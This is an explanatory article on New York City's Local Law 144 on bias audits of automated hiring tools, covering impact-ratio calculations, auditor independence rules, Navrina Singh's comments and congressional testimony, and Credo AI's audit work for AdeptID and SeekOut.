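# Navrina Singh and Credo AI on New York City's Local Law 144 and bias audits of hiring algorithms

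## What Local Law 144 requires

Navrina Singh is the founder and chief executive of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and reviews for checking that an organisation's AI systems meet legal and internal standards. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. Singh welcomed the law and told the city what she thought it lacked, while her company sold help to businesses that had to comply.

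The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer or employment agency to screen job candidates with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) only if the tool has had a bias audit within the year before its use and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The same requirements apply to promotions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, later wrote rules that set almost all the other requirements, including the audit's calculations.

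### From bill to enforcement

The City Council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 on November 10, 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law on December 11, according to the lawyers Friedman and Richards (2021) in *New York City Imposes Stringent Requirements on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The law was to take effect on January 1, 2023, which gave DCWP about a year to write the rules.

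The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) addressed the fines first, in a rule that also covered foie gras and cinema captions, *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022). Singh filed written comments on that rule on June 6, 2022, more than three months before the department published anything on how to conduct an audit. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) records that the department published a first draft of the audit rules on September 23, 2022, and a second on December 23, and that a public hearing followed each.

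The city delayed enforcement twice. It first moved the date from January 1 to April 15, 2023, according to a marketing post by Credo AI, and then to July 5, according to a later post by a member of the company's staff, *NYC Releases Final Rules for Automated Employment Decision Systems* (Aldana, 2023). The city published the final rules on April 6, 2023. They took legal effect on May 6, according to the codified text of DCWP's rules, but the date that mattered to employers was July 5, when the department began enforcing them.

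### Which tools count

The law defines an AEDT as software that uses AI, machine learning or other statistical and data-analysis methods to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The software counts as an AEDT only if employers use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

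"Substantially assist" could cover nearly any software a recruiter glances at. The final rules narrow the phrase to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the output alone and considers nothing else.
2. The employer weighs the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any other single one.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision.

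If a company gives a résumé score 40% of the weight in its decision, and an interview and a skills test 30% each, the résumé scorer is an AEDT because its score counts for more than any other factor. If the company instead weights all three equally, the same software falls outside the law, even though a low score can still lead to an applicant's rejection. Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool, and the employer is the one who knows the weights.

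DCWP narrowed the definition of an AEDT in one way and broadened it in another as it redrafted the rules. The September 2022 draft covered outputs that "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final text keeps only "overrule". The department also dropped a condition that would have limited the law to models refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. A computer must still at least partly choose the inputs, and how much each one counts, to improve the accuracy of a prediction or classification, so a points formula that a manager wrote by hand is not an AEDT.

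DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains where and when the law applies. The law covers screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also applies to employment agencies located in the city.

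### The two impact ratios

The law requires the auditor to test for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice produces markedly worse results for a protected group. The required test covers sex and race or ethnicity, but not age or disability. It uses the categories on the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

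DCWP's rules turn the test into a number, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the formula is:

Impact ratio = selection rate for a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 170 of 500 women, the selection rates are 40% for men and 34% for women. The impact ratio for women is 34 ÷ 40, or 0.85. The ratio for men, the most selected category, is 1.00 because their rate is divided by itself.

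Many tools only produce a score. For those, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and works out each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above that median:

Impact ratio = scoring rate for a category ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring category

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the overall median, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67.

The September draft had compared average scores instead, and DCWP switched to the median in December. The new measure does not account for how far above or below the median each person scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and an employer who interviews only the top ten would interview no women. In its January 2023 comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), Holistic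 AI, a company that audits such tools, raised a related concern that the metric can be misleading when scores form two separate clusters.

The auditor must run the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which the rules call intersectional categories. The combined figures can differ greatly from the separate ones. In a sample audit in DCWP's final rules, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82 and Asian applicants have 0.65. Asian women have 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men.

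### The four-fifths rule, and the missing pass mark

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law associated with the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an impact ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The 0.67 above falls below this threshold, while the 0.85 does not.

The four-fifths test is crude. Fred Oswald of Rice University, commenting on the draft rules in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), showed how much its result depends on the overall selection rate. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail the test, though they differ by only half a percentage point. Rates of 76% and 95% pass, with a ratio of exactly 0.80, even though the gap is 19 points and the lower group is rejected nearly five times as often (24% against 5%).

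Neither Local Law 144 nor its rules adopt the four-fifths rule or any other passing threshold, though DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish the 0.33 ratio from the sample table and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. It might well be violating federal, state or city bans on discrimination, however, and a bad published ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues under them.

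Two federal sources that the city borrowed from may change. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the EEO-1 report, though the law firm Seyfarth notes that the commission's 2-1 vote only opened a comment period. If the EEOC abolishes the report, the city's rules will define their categories by reference to a report that employers no longer file, and DCWP may have to restate them. The EEOC also plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. That would not change the city's calculations, because DCWP wrote both formulas into its own rules.

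### What data the auditor may use

The audit must use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real candidates. Several employers can share one audit of the same product and pool their records. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before.

The employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for similar work. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company Parity audits hiring models, warned in her comments on the first draft that a tool could treat nurses fairly and discriminate against engineers without the combined figures showing it. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women who apply for nursing jobs, but 50 of 100 men and only 20 of 100 women who apply for engineering jobs. The ratio for women would be 0.40 in engineering but 0.95 in the pooled audit.

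If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that is not historical. DCWP set no standard for statistical significance or for the quality of test data. The published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was generated and obtained. An employer with three years of adequate records cannot choose test data instead.

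Many employers and vendors do not know their applicants' race or sex. Some had hoped to use software that guesses race from details such as name and address, but DCWP prohibited any use of inferred data. Auditors leave people of unknown race or sex out of the calculation, and the summary must state how many there were. The city's example of a selection tool includes 250 such people, in addition to 2,571 whose category is known.

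The auditor may also leave out of the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary justifies the omission and still gives the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. DCWP allowed this because ratios for small groups can be unreliable. In the same example, the only ratio below 0.80 is the 0.789 for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, so the figure is mostly noise. But because those 17 women are under 1% of the sample, an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio that fails the four-fifths rule.

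### Who counts as independent

In the September 2022 draft an independent auditor was anyone "not involved in using or developing" the tool. Mike Fetzer, who commented several times on the drafts, pointed out that a vendor could then audit its own product as long as a different team did the work. DCWP rewrote the definition in December. Under the final rules an auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment", and is not independent if the auditor:

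- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with an employer or agency that wants to use the tool or with the vendor that developed or distributes it;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those companies at any point during the audit.

Anyone who has worked on the tool is permanently disqualified from auditing it. Someone who once worked for the vendor can still qualify if the job did not involve the tool and ended before the audit began. The definition of an independent auditor has no clause on the auditor's fee. A vendor may commission the audit of its product and coordinate the data for it, but the legal duty stays with the employer. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

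### Publication, notice and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and ratios, and the date it began using the tool. A link to a page with this information is enough. The employer must keep the information up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

The notice to candidates must name the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. An employer can post one general notice on the jobs section of its website and, after ten business days, use the tool on applicants for any position, whenever it advertises the job. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system that had received 368,536 applications in a year, objected that a ten-day wait would delay urgent hiring, but an employer that has already posted the general notice does not have to wait again for each opening.

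The law requires employers to give candidates a notice that lets them request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", but DCWP's rules say employers need not provide an alternative process. Fetzer asked the department why an employer should have to explain how to request something it can refuse. The final rules still let employers refuse.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. At the maximum rates, an employer that used one unaudited tool for 30 days would owe $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29, or $44,000 in total, for the missing audit. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) interpreted DCWP's penalty rule as making that a daily violation too.

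Anyone can complain to DCWP about a missing audit, summary or notice. The department refers claims that a tool discriminates to the city's Commission on Human Rights rather than judging them itself, and the law leaves candidates free to sue.

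## Singh's case for mandatory audits and her criticisms of the law

Singh set out her view of Local Law 144 in a letter she signed for Credo AI (2022) on June 6, 2022, the last day for comments on the city's proposed fines. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) listed them as $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for any after that. Singh praised the law, pointed out seven gaps in it and described Credo AI's software, but did not comment on the amounts of the fines.

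### Was the city first?

Singh welcomed the law because it set a precedent that other cities, states and national governments could follow, and because it brought "a certain level of transparency" by making employers disclose audit results.

She also wrote that the city had acted "before any other jurisdiction in the US or Europe", which is too broad. Illinois and Maryland already had laws against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, as Marketplace reported in *New NYC law restricts hiring based on artificial intelligence*. Those laws were much narrower, dealing with video interview tools, and facial recognition in particular, according to Burns (2021) in *New York City Passed a Flawed Effort to Regulate AI in Recruiting*. Singh's claim does hold for audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' compliance, describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias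 audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, also made the broader claim, telling Fortune in November 2021 that the bill was the first attempt at such regulation by any US government.

Her prediction about precedent had some early support. By January 2023 the law was informing bills in New York State and New Jersey, according to a letter from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023).

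### Her seven points and the final rules

DCWP's final rules, published ten months after Singh's letter, addressed some of the gaps she had listed, but there is no evidence that her letter influenced them. She wrote before the department had published any audit rules, DCWP attributes its later changes to comments on its two drafts, and other commenters raised several of the same problems.

Singh thought the law's most significant gap was the meaning of "bias audit". The law required a test for disparate impact but otherwise defined neither "bias" nor "audit". The rules partly filled this gap by specifying the calculations that every audit must include, but their definition of "bias audit" only refers back to the law, and they don't describe how an auditor should check the data or examine the tool. The Future of Privacy Forum raised this in January 2023, when it asked for procedures that would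 show whether an audit "was done correctly or adequately".

Singh also argued that an auditor who makes up the rules of an audit and then applies them has a conflict of interest, so someone outside both the vendor and the employer should write them. The final rules largely addressed this concern because DCWP wrote the formulas itself, but the auditor still has some discretion. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked DCWP whether the city would define "sufficient" historical data or leave that to the auditor. DCWP never set a threshold, so an auditor can affect the result by deciding that an employer has too little historical data and using test data instead.

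Singh also asked who would count as an independent auditor, whether a company could audit its own tool, and whether a Big Four accounting firm hired for the audit would have to keep its advisory work separate. The rules prohibit self-auditing but leave open whether a firm has a disqualifying financial interest if it earns consulting fees from the employer for unrelated work. The US Chamber of Commerce thought the new definition of an independent auditor was already too strict and asked DCWP to return to the looser wording of September 2022.

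Singh feared that auditors would only check results against the four-fifths rule, which she wrote would "add no value to the protection of candidates". The final rules mostly left this problem in place. They require intersectional ratios, but an auditor can comply by calculating the ratios and doing nothing else.

"No value" is an exaggeration, because an applicant or a regulator can learn something useful from a ratio as low as the 0.33 for Asian women in the city's sample audit. Singh herself praised the law for making employers disclose such results. Her stronger argument is that a simple ratio does not address "the new risks introduced by algorithmic systems", but she did not say what those risks were or which tests would detect them.

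According to Singh, the council's first public draft of the bill covered more protected groups than the law did. She asked the city to add disability, age and sexual orientation to the mandatory audit, but the final rules did not add them. Adding them would have been difficult because, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, applicants may not want to tell an employer about a disability or their sexual orientation, and auditors cannot easily estimate either. An impact ratio for disabled applicants would therefore cover only those who chose to disclose a disability. Singh does not address this problem in her letter.

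Singh did write more generally that an auditor needs the model and the demographic data, even when the vendor controls one and the employer the other, along with the outcomes for each group. The rules partly meet this need. Employers that already use a tool must supply their records for a pooled audit, but the vendor does not have to let the auditor examine the model, because the auditor can calculate the impact ratio from results alone. An employer that collects no demographic data can use test data instead, according to JD Supra's *New NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection FAQ*.

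An example in *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh* (2022), which she submitted to a House subcommittee that September, shows why access to the model matters. An AI system trained mainly on men's résumés gave lower priority to résumés containing the word "women's". An auditor could see from the results alone that women did badly, but with access to the model could also find out why, by submitting the same résumé with and without the word.

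Finally, Singh wanted the published summary to be detailed enough for candidates and the public to understand how a tool works and "for which groups they work better", and she wanted employers and vendors to keep a fuller version of the results. Under the final rules, candidates can see each group's rates and ratios, but the summary doesn't have to explain how the tool works, and no one has to keep the full audit report.

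Credo AI was more favourable in an unsigned marketing post about DCWP's December 2022 draft. It told employers the draft brought "necessary clarifications" on auditors, calculations and intersectional groups, and invited them to request a product demonstration. The post does not mention age, disability or sexual orientation, but since Singh did not sign it, it is not evidence that she had changed her mind about them.

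### From disclosure to standards

Singh made a broader case for mandatory disclosure in two statements to Congress. She testified to the House subcommittee on September 29, 2022, six days after DCWP published its first draft of the audit rules. She wrote the second, *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI on November 29, 2023, nearly five months after the city began enforcing the law.

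Neither written statement names Local Law 144. The Senate statement lists recent advances in AI regulation, including a White House executive order and the expected EU AI Act, but not the New York law. Her 2022 remark about precedent could be read to mean that the law was an early test of mandated accountability, but she did not write that.

In the House testimony, Singh wrote that many companies that test their own systems are reluctant to publish the results because they do not know how the results compare with competitors' or whether outsiders would consider them good or bad. If the government makes every company disclose, she argued, regulators and customers can compare the results and see what is typical. Those comparisons become benchmarks, which standards bodies can turn into requirements. She wrote that "reporting is the step that gets us to standards that can be enforced".

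Singh wanted a mandate because no vendor has much reason to be the first to publish its audit results. If only one vendor publishes, and its résumé screener has an impact ratio of 0.78 for women, customers may see a figure below four-fifths and go elsewhere, perhaps to a competitor whose unpublished ratio is 0.60. If 50 vendors have to publish, customers can see whether 0.78 is better or worse than most.

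Another witness at the hearing, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, instead called prescriptive regulation premature and preferred voluntary frameworks, according to the transcript, *Trustworthy AI* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2023). Singh rejected the idea that regulation would drive AI companies abroad or cause the technology to stagnate. In her experience, companies wanted guidance. She told the subcommittee's chair, Haley Stevens, that they were "still struggling with what does good look like".

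Singh's argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to standards. A benchmark shows what is typical, which may not be acceptable. If most résumé screeners advance Black applicants at 70% of the rate for white applicants, a benchmark could make that ratio look normal. Singh mostly left the decision about what the limit should be to standards bodies and partnerships between government and industry. Her argument also depends on most companies publishing their audits, and *Null Compliance* found audit reports from few New York employers.

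By 2023 Singh wanted companies to disclose much more than the city requires. In her Senate statement, she imagined a "report card" for every AI system, covering its performance, robustness, fairness and risks. The ratios in a New York audit would be only part of the fairness section. She also wanted companies to report what percentage of their investment goes to AI safety and governance, and how they oversee their systems before and after deployment.

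Singh also spoke at a webinar about the New York law on December 1, 2022, which Credo AI's *NYC Bias Audit* (2022) advertised as a guide to the new requirements. The announcement does not include her views. The follow-up on January 26, 2023, Credo AI's *AI Bias Audit* (2023), featured two company staff members and two outside experts, but not Singh. No later public remark in which she names the law has been found, though she may have discussed it in podcast interviews. She did not mention the law in Nextgov's *Expert Analysis of Dangerous Artificial Intelligences in Government* (2022), a November 2022 interview in which she warned that AI can screen out qualified job candidates because of their gender.

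### Snapshots and grace periods

Singh told the House subcommittee that no one should judge an AI system responsible based on "one point-in-time snapshot". She wanted companies to evaluate systems continuously, from design through use, and to report the results. Credo AI sells software for doing this.

Local Law 144 requires one audit a year. DCWP's rules do not require a new audit when a vendor changes its model, so if an auditor examines a tool on March 1 and the vendor retrains it on April 1, an employer could use the new version for eleven months before the next audit is due. The old audit might not reflect how the new version performs. Singh wrote in her June 2022 letter that companies must document changes to data and models, but her recommendations to the city did not include more frequent audits.

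In the Senate statement, Singh proposed "AI assurance sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies could test their systems and get feedback from regulators. A company in a sandbox would have a "grace period" to adapt to new rules without an immediate risk of penalties. She thought early mistakes were inevitable in such a new field and that companies would make a more sincere effort if they did not fear being fined for them.

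New York offered nothing like this. In its 2022 proposal on fines, DCWP noted that employers would have no "cure period", meaning time to fix a violation before paying a fine, because the law did not provide one. Singh did not object to that in her letter. The city's two postponements gave employers six more months to prepare, but not a regulator's opinion of their tools.

Singh did not say whether companies in a sandbox for hiring software could use their tools on real applicants during the grace period. If they could, some applicants could lose a job because of a biased tool while the company learned without penalty. Mistakes would harm no one if companies tested the tools on old records instead, and her reference to a "controlled setting" suggests this safer version.

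### Equal outcomes and equal accuracy

Singh told Congress twice that fairness has no single definition. In her House testimony, she explained this by distinguishing two ways to measure bias. "Parity of outcomes" means that a system gives a benefit to different groups at the same or a similar rate. Her example was a candidate-ranking system that recommends Black women for hiring about as often as white men. "Parity of performance" means that a system is equally accurate for different groups. Her example was software that looks for cancer in medical scans.

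Equal outcomes would be the wrong goal for cancer detection, because some groups get certain cancers more often. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men have breast cancer, and that a system detects 90 of the women's cancers and 9 of the men's, with no false alarms. It flags women ten times as often as men, but it is equally accurate for both because it misses 10% of cancers in each group. To flag men as often as women, it would have to wrongly diagnose 81 healthy men. Singh suggested comparing the rates of missed cancers, because telling a sick patient that they are healthy can be fatal.

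The city's impact ratio measures parity of outcomes, the kind of fairness Singh illustrated with hiring, but not accuracy. Suppose 100 white men and 100 Black women apply for a job, and 50 people in each group are qualified. A tool advances 40 from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But 38 of the 40 white men it advances are qualified, compared with 20 of the 40 Black women. For Black women, the tool does no better than picking names at random. It rejects 30 of the 50 qualified Black women, compared with 12 of the 50 qualified white men.

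An audit under Local Law 144 would not detect this, and candidates could not learn from the published summary which groups the tool "works better" for, in the sense of being more accurate. But accuracy is hard to measure in hiring. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, while an employer usually never finds out whether the people it rejected would have been good at the job. Selection rates can be calculated without that information, so they are a practical choice for a minimum test.

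### Can a law fix one metric?

Singh wanted assessors to choose metrics to suit each system and its use, but she also wanted benchmarks and enforceable standards, which require companies to measure the same thing. Representative Jake LaTurner raised this problem at the House hearing, asking her how Congress could write meaningful regulation if fairness depends so much on context.

Singh answered that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting a good example by working with industry on context-specific standards. She added that transparency reporting would help with benchmarking. When LaTurner asked what Congress could do better, she recommended metrics and reporting requirements based on a system's use and its effect on people. The NIST project she was praising, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary, so it could not show how a law should choose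 and enforce a metric.

Singh gave a better answer in her written testimony, where she advised policymakers to write rules for specific contexts and let companies' reports gradually reveal which standards work. On this view, a legislature should not choose one definition of fairness for all AI, but it can choose a measure for one use, require everyone to report it and revise it later. Local Law 144 roughly fits this approach. It covers only hiring and promotion and uses the type of metric she associated with hiring. The rules describe the calculations as a minimum, so auditors can add other tests.

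A common minimum also supports her argument about disclosure. If one vendor published selection rates and another published error rates, customers could not compare them and no benchmark would emerge. The drawbacks are that the same ratio has to be used for résumé screeners and personality tests, or for nurses and engineers, and that employers have little reason to pay for tests the law doesn't require.

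Her letter and her testimony are also in some tension over who should choose the metrics. She told the city that someone outside the vendor and the employer must write the audit rules. Less than four months later, she told Congress that the organisation building an AI system "should be consulted" about acceptable performance metrics. The two positions are compatible if a regulator listens to vendors and then decides for itself, as DCWP did with its drafts. If vendors can choose among several metrics, they can pick the one that makes their product look best.

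## Credo AI's hiring audits and the question of independence

To help companies with Local Law 144, Credo AI offered software for testing their hiring tools and a review of the results by its own staff. Nearly everything known about this work comes from Credo AI's staff posts and marketing pages and from its clients' statements. Singh signed none of these accounts.

### The Policy Pack and Lens

Credo AI coined the term Policy Pack for a part of its software that turns a law, a standard or a company's own policy into requirements for an AI system. Its research team writes the packs, which Credo AI's *Policy Intelligence* describes as "checklists of actionable steps". On the sales page for the New York pack, *Request a Demo of NYC Local Law No. 144 Policy Pack*, Credo AI promised buyers they would understand their obligations more easily, test their systems against the law and set up processes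 for staying compliant.

The tests ran in Credo AI Lens, a free, open-source Python toolkit. Lens applied existing fairness and performance tests to a company's model and data, and Credo AI's platform could put the results into a report. In an introduction to Lens, Credo AI called it the platform's core testing tool and acknowledged that the selection of tests "represents Credo AI's point of view" on which were most useful.

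Employers could also use the pack to check their vendors. Credo AI's *Evaluating Third Party AI/ML for Legal Risk & Regulatory Compliance* describes an unnamed Fortune 500 financial company that asked each of its HR vendors for evidence. The vendors uploaded documents and test results, which the company's own risk team approved or rejected. According to Credo AI, the team found one tool that was out of compliance. Credo AI wrote the case study before the law took effect, so the employer was not yet breaking the law by using the tool.

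Credo AI published the last of Lens's 24 releases on May 3, 2023, two months before the city began enforcing the law, according to RepositoryStats' *credo-ai / credoai_lens*. The company last changed the code on June 13, 2024, and has since archived the project with a warning that it is "no longer maintained", according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lens by Credo AI*.

The Policy Pack has lasted longer than Lens, and in 2026 Credo AI's *Comply with emerging regulations* still lists Local Law 144 among the laws its platform supports and offers templates and "audit-ready documentation". IBM sells compliance add-ons built on the packs, according to a Credo AI press release. In a September 2026 post about a standard for AI agents, Credo AI wrote that it was building "a stronger path to independent audit", which suggests preparing clients for an auditor more than acting as one. The menu on the same page lists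 advisory services, vendor risk checks and help with becoming "audit ready", but no bias audit of hiring tools.

### The AdeptID case

AdeptID makes software that matches people to jobs. It used Credo AI's platform to assess a tool that helps identify promising candidates for apprenticeship-based training and employment. Doria (2023), in *Local Law No. 144*, a post for Credo AI, described the work in these steps:

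1. Credo AI's policy team concluded that the law applied to AdeptID's tool and that it needed a bias audit every year.
2. The two companies created a custom Policy Pack. It combined the legal requirements with AdeptID's internal measures of bias, and presented the information in a way that suited AdeptID's customers.
3. AdeptID's own data scientists tested the models for performance and fairness in Lens.
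4. The platform generated a standard Local Law 144 report, with the results of AdeptID's extra measures added.
5. Credo AI updated the pack to match DCWP's December 2022 draft rules.
6. Credo AI's staff reviewed the report, and gave AdeptID recommendations for reducing bias and improving compliance.

Credo AI could not have determined for all of AdeptID's customers at once whether the law applied, because coverage depends on how each employer uses a tool. The duty to have an audit falls on those employers, not on AdeptID. Doria did not explain why the policy team concluded that the law applied, and the post ends with a disclaimer that it is not legal advice.

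Doria's post appeared on February 8, 2023, two months before DCWP published the final rules. Any compliance it described was therefore with a draft.

*Beyond Compliance*, an unsigned Credo AI case study, claims that AdeptID achieved "100% governance" in two months, "3x faster and cheaper" than the usual method of hiring consultants. The case study doesn't give a price for either Credo AI's work or a consultant's. The 100% is a score against Credo AI's checklist, not a finding by the city. A later version of the case study, *How (And Why) AdeptID Achieved EU AI Act Compliance for Talent Matching*, repeats the New York claims under a new headline figure of "10x faster". That figure is about the EU AI Act and comes from AdeptID's chief data scientist, who was comparing the platform with doing the work manually.

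None of these accounts gives an impact ratio, a sample size or a fault that Credo AI's reviewers found. No public copy of AdeptID's report is known. The law did not require AdeptID to publish one, but without it nobody outside the two companies can tell how the tool performed or how thorough the review was.

*Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI assurance tools, describes the limits more openly. It does not name the startup, but the details match AdeptID's case. Much of the wording also matches Doria's, so the entry does not independently confirm that AdeptID complied.

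The startup had self-reported demographic data. According to the OECD entry, such data can be incomplete or unrepresentative because people may withhold their race or sex out of concern for privacy or fear of discrimination. Some people misunderstand the question or give the answer they think looks best, and the data may not be available when the assessors need it.

Missing answers about race can change the result of an audit. Suppose a tool assesses 200 white and 100 Black applicants. All the white applicants report their race, and the tool selects 100 of them, or 50%. Only 60 of the Black applicants report theirs, and the tool selects 30 of those, also 50%. The audit shows an impact ratio of 1.00. But if the tool selects only 8 of the 40 Black applicants who do not answer, the true selection rate for Black applicants is 38% and the true ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

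### The SeekOut audit

SeekOut, a company in Bellevue, Washington, sells software that recruiters use to search a database of potential candidates. In March 2024, its vice president of legal, Sam Shaddox, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, about an audit by Credo AI. The audit examined how the AI features in SeekOut's products performed for different demographic groups. One test checked whether searches for various job titles gave results "representative of expected demographic information".

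This test compares the people a search returns with a benchmark, while an impact ratio compares the rates at which groups are selected. Suppose the benchmark for software engineers is 20% women. A search that returns 80 men and 20 women matches it. But if the database contains 600 suitable men and 300 suitable women, the search returned 13.3% of the men and 6.7% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.50.

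The result therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and neither Shaddox nor SeekOut's public statements explain where the expected figures came from. If they came from the current workforce, a search engine could pass by reproducing an existing imbalance.

Shaddox said that attention from regulators, including the New York City Council, had prompted the audit. But Local Law 144 may not cover this use of SeekOut, because DCWP's guidance excludes searches of a résumé bank. A benchmark test could still be useful, since it can reveal a skewed search before anyone has applied.

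SeekOut's *Embracing Responsible AI for a Better HR Future* describes the work as a "comprehensive third-party AI bias audit" and Credo AI as "an independent organization". Another SeekOut statement mentions the audit. Neither gives results or claims that the audit met Local Law 144's requirements, and there is no known public copy of the report.

### Supplier, reviewer or auditor

Credo AI could have had three different roles in a hiring audit, and the city's independence rule applies only to the legal auditor.

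| Role | What is known about Credo AI | Does the city's rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying software for a company's own tests | AdeptID's data scientists used Lens and a Policy Pack | No |
| Reviewing a client's report | Credo AI reviewed AdeptID's report | Only if an employer relies on the review as its legal bias audit |
| Acting as the legal auditor | SeekOut calls Credo AI its auditor, but does not mention Local Law 144 in describing the audit; Doria does not call Credo AI AdeptID's auditor | Yes |

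AdeptID's data scientists could not have been the legal auditor, because they worked for the company that built the tool. If one of AdeptID's customers relied on the report to comply with the law, an independent party must have evaluated the tool, and Credo AI is the only candidate in the public accounts. The OECD entry is confusing on this point because it says the startup "was able to produce a bias audit".

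It is unclear whether Credo AI's review would have been enough, because DCWP's guidance does not address whether an auditor may check calculations that the vendor ran. Eightfold AI, which also sells hiring software, has a similar arrangement. It tested its own model in January 2026, and BABL AI, a specialist AI auditor, audited it in March, according to Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI*. AdeptID's customers would need to know at least who ran the tests, who audited them and when, to decide whether they could rely on its report.

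Nothing in the public accounts shows that Credo AI would have failed the independence test, or suggests that it employed AdeptID's staff, owned part of either client or used their tools to hire people. The hardest question is whether it helped to develop AdeptID's tool. Doria wrote that AdeptID was looking for a partner to assist with "its auditing and responsible design", and Credo AI recommended ways to reduce bias. If AdeptID had changed its model on that advice and Credo AI had then audited the new version, a critic could argue that Credo AI was auditing its own work. But the accounts do not mention any change to the model, and DCWP's guidance does not specify whether such advice counts as involvement in development.

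Singh had set a different test in her 2022 letter for Credo AI, that an auditor should not also write the rules of the audit. Credo AI's work on the impact ratios passes this test because DCWP wrote the formulas. The custom part of AdeptID's Policy Pack does not, because AdeptID and Credo AI chose the additional measures and Credo AI then reviewed the report that included them. This matters less if the additional measures only supplement the legally required ones than if a vendor uses them to draw attention away from a poor impact ratio, and there is no evidence that AdeptID used them that way.

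Credo AI's best defence is that it does not build hiring tools and did not choose the legal metric. The impact ratio is the same whichever company's software calculates it. It is also normal for auditors to charge a fee. In a July 2026 audit statement published by Eightfold AI, BABL AI answers the same concern by saying that its fees are "unrelated to the opinion rendered".

The opposing worry is that Credo AI had more than a fee at stake. AdeptID bought Credo AI's software as well as the review, so a reviewer who found a fault in the checklist or the report template would have been criticising Credo AI's own product. A severe review might also have lost Credo AI a subscription. Even with a fixed formula, someone has to decide which records to include and whether there are enough of them.

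Those decisions can matter more than the arithmetic. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* warns that combining data incorrectly can hide real disparities or create false ones. Andrew Gadomski, whose firm Aspen Analytics conducts bias audits, told SHRM that vendors should not be allowed to filter their own data for an auditor. He was wary of auditors who ask for a spreadsheet, because they cannot know whether it represents the vendor's data.

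No account of the AdeptID case mentions whether Credo AI saw the underlying records. If it saw only the report, it could have checked the calculations but not whether the data was complete. That would be a more serious weakness than the fee, and would apply even to a reviewer with no commercial interest in the result.

Credo AI also held a webinar with SeekOut on December 14, 2022, in which Shaddox and Credo AI's head of product discussed how vendors could help employers comply. A buyer who reads that Credo AI is an "independent organization" might want to know about the webinar, though it does not give Credo AI a financial interest in SeekOut. Credo AI's January 2023 webinar similarly featured the chief executive of BABL AI.

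### What an audit costs and how to choose an auditor

Credo AI's public accounts don't include a price for a hiring review. Pandologic, a recruitment technology company, told SHRM that an audit by its auditor, Vera, could cost $20,000 to $75,000, depending on how complex the products were and how much analysis they needed.

Such an audit can go well beyond impact ratios. Vera examined which of Pandologic's models might introduce bias, including one that advertises jobs in additional ZIP codes. It found that adding ZIP codes made the audience more diverse by race and gender. The quoted price therefore does not show what the city's minimum calculations cost alone.

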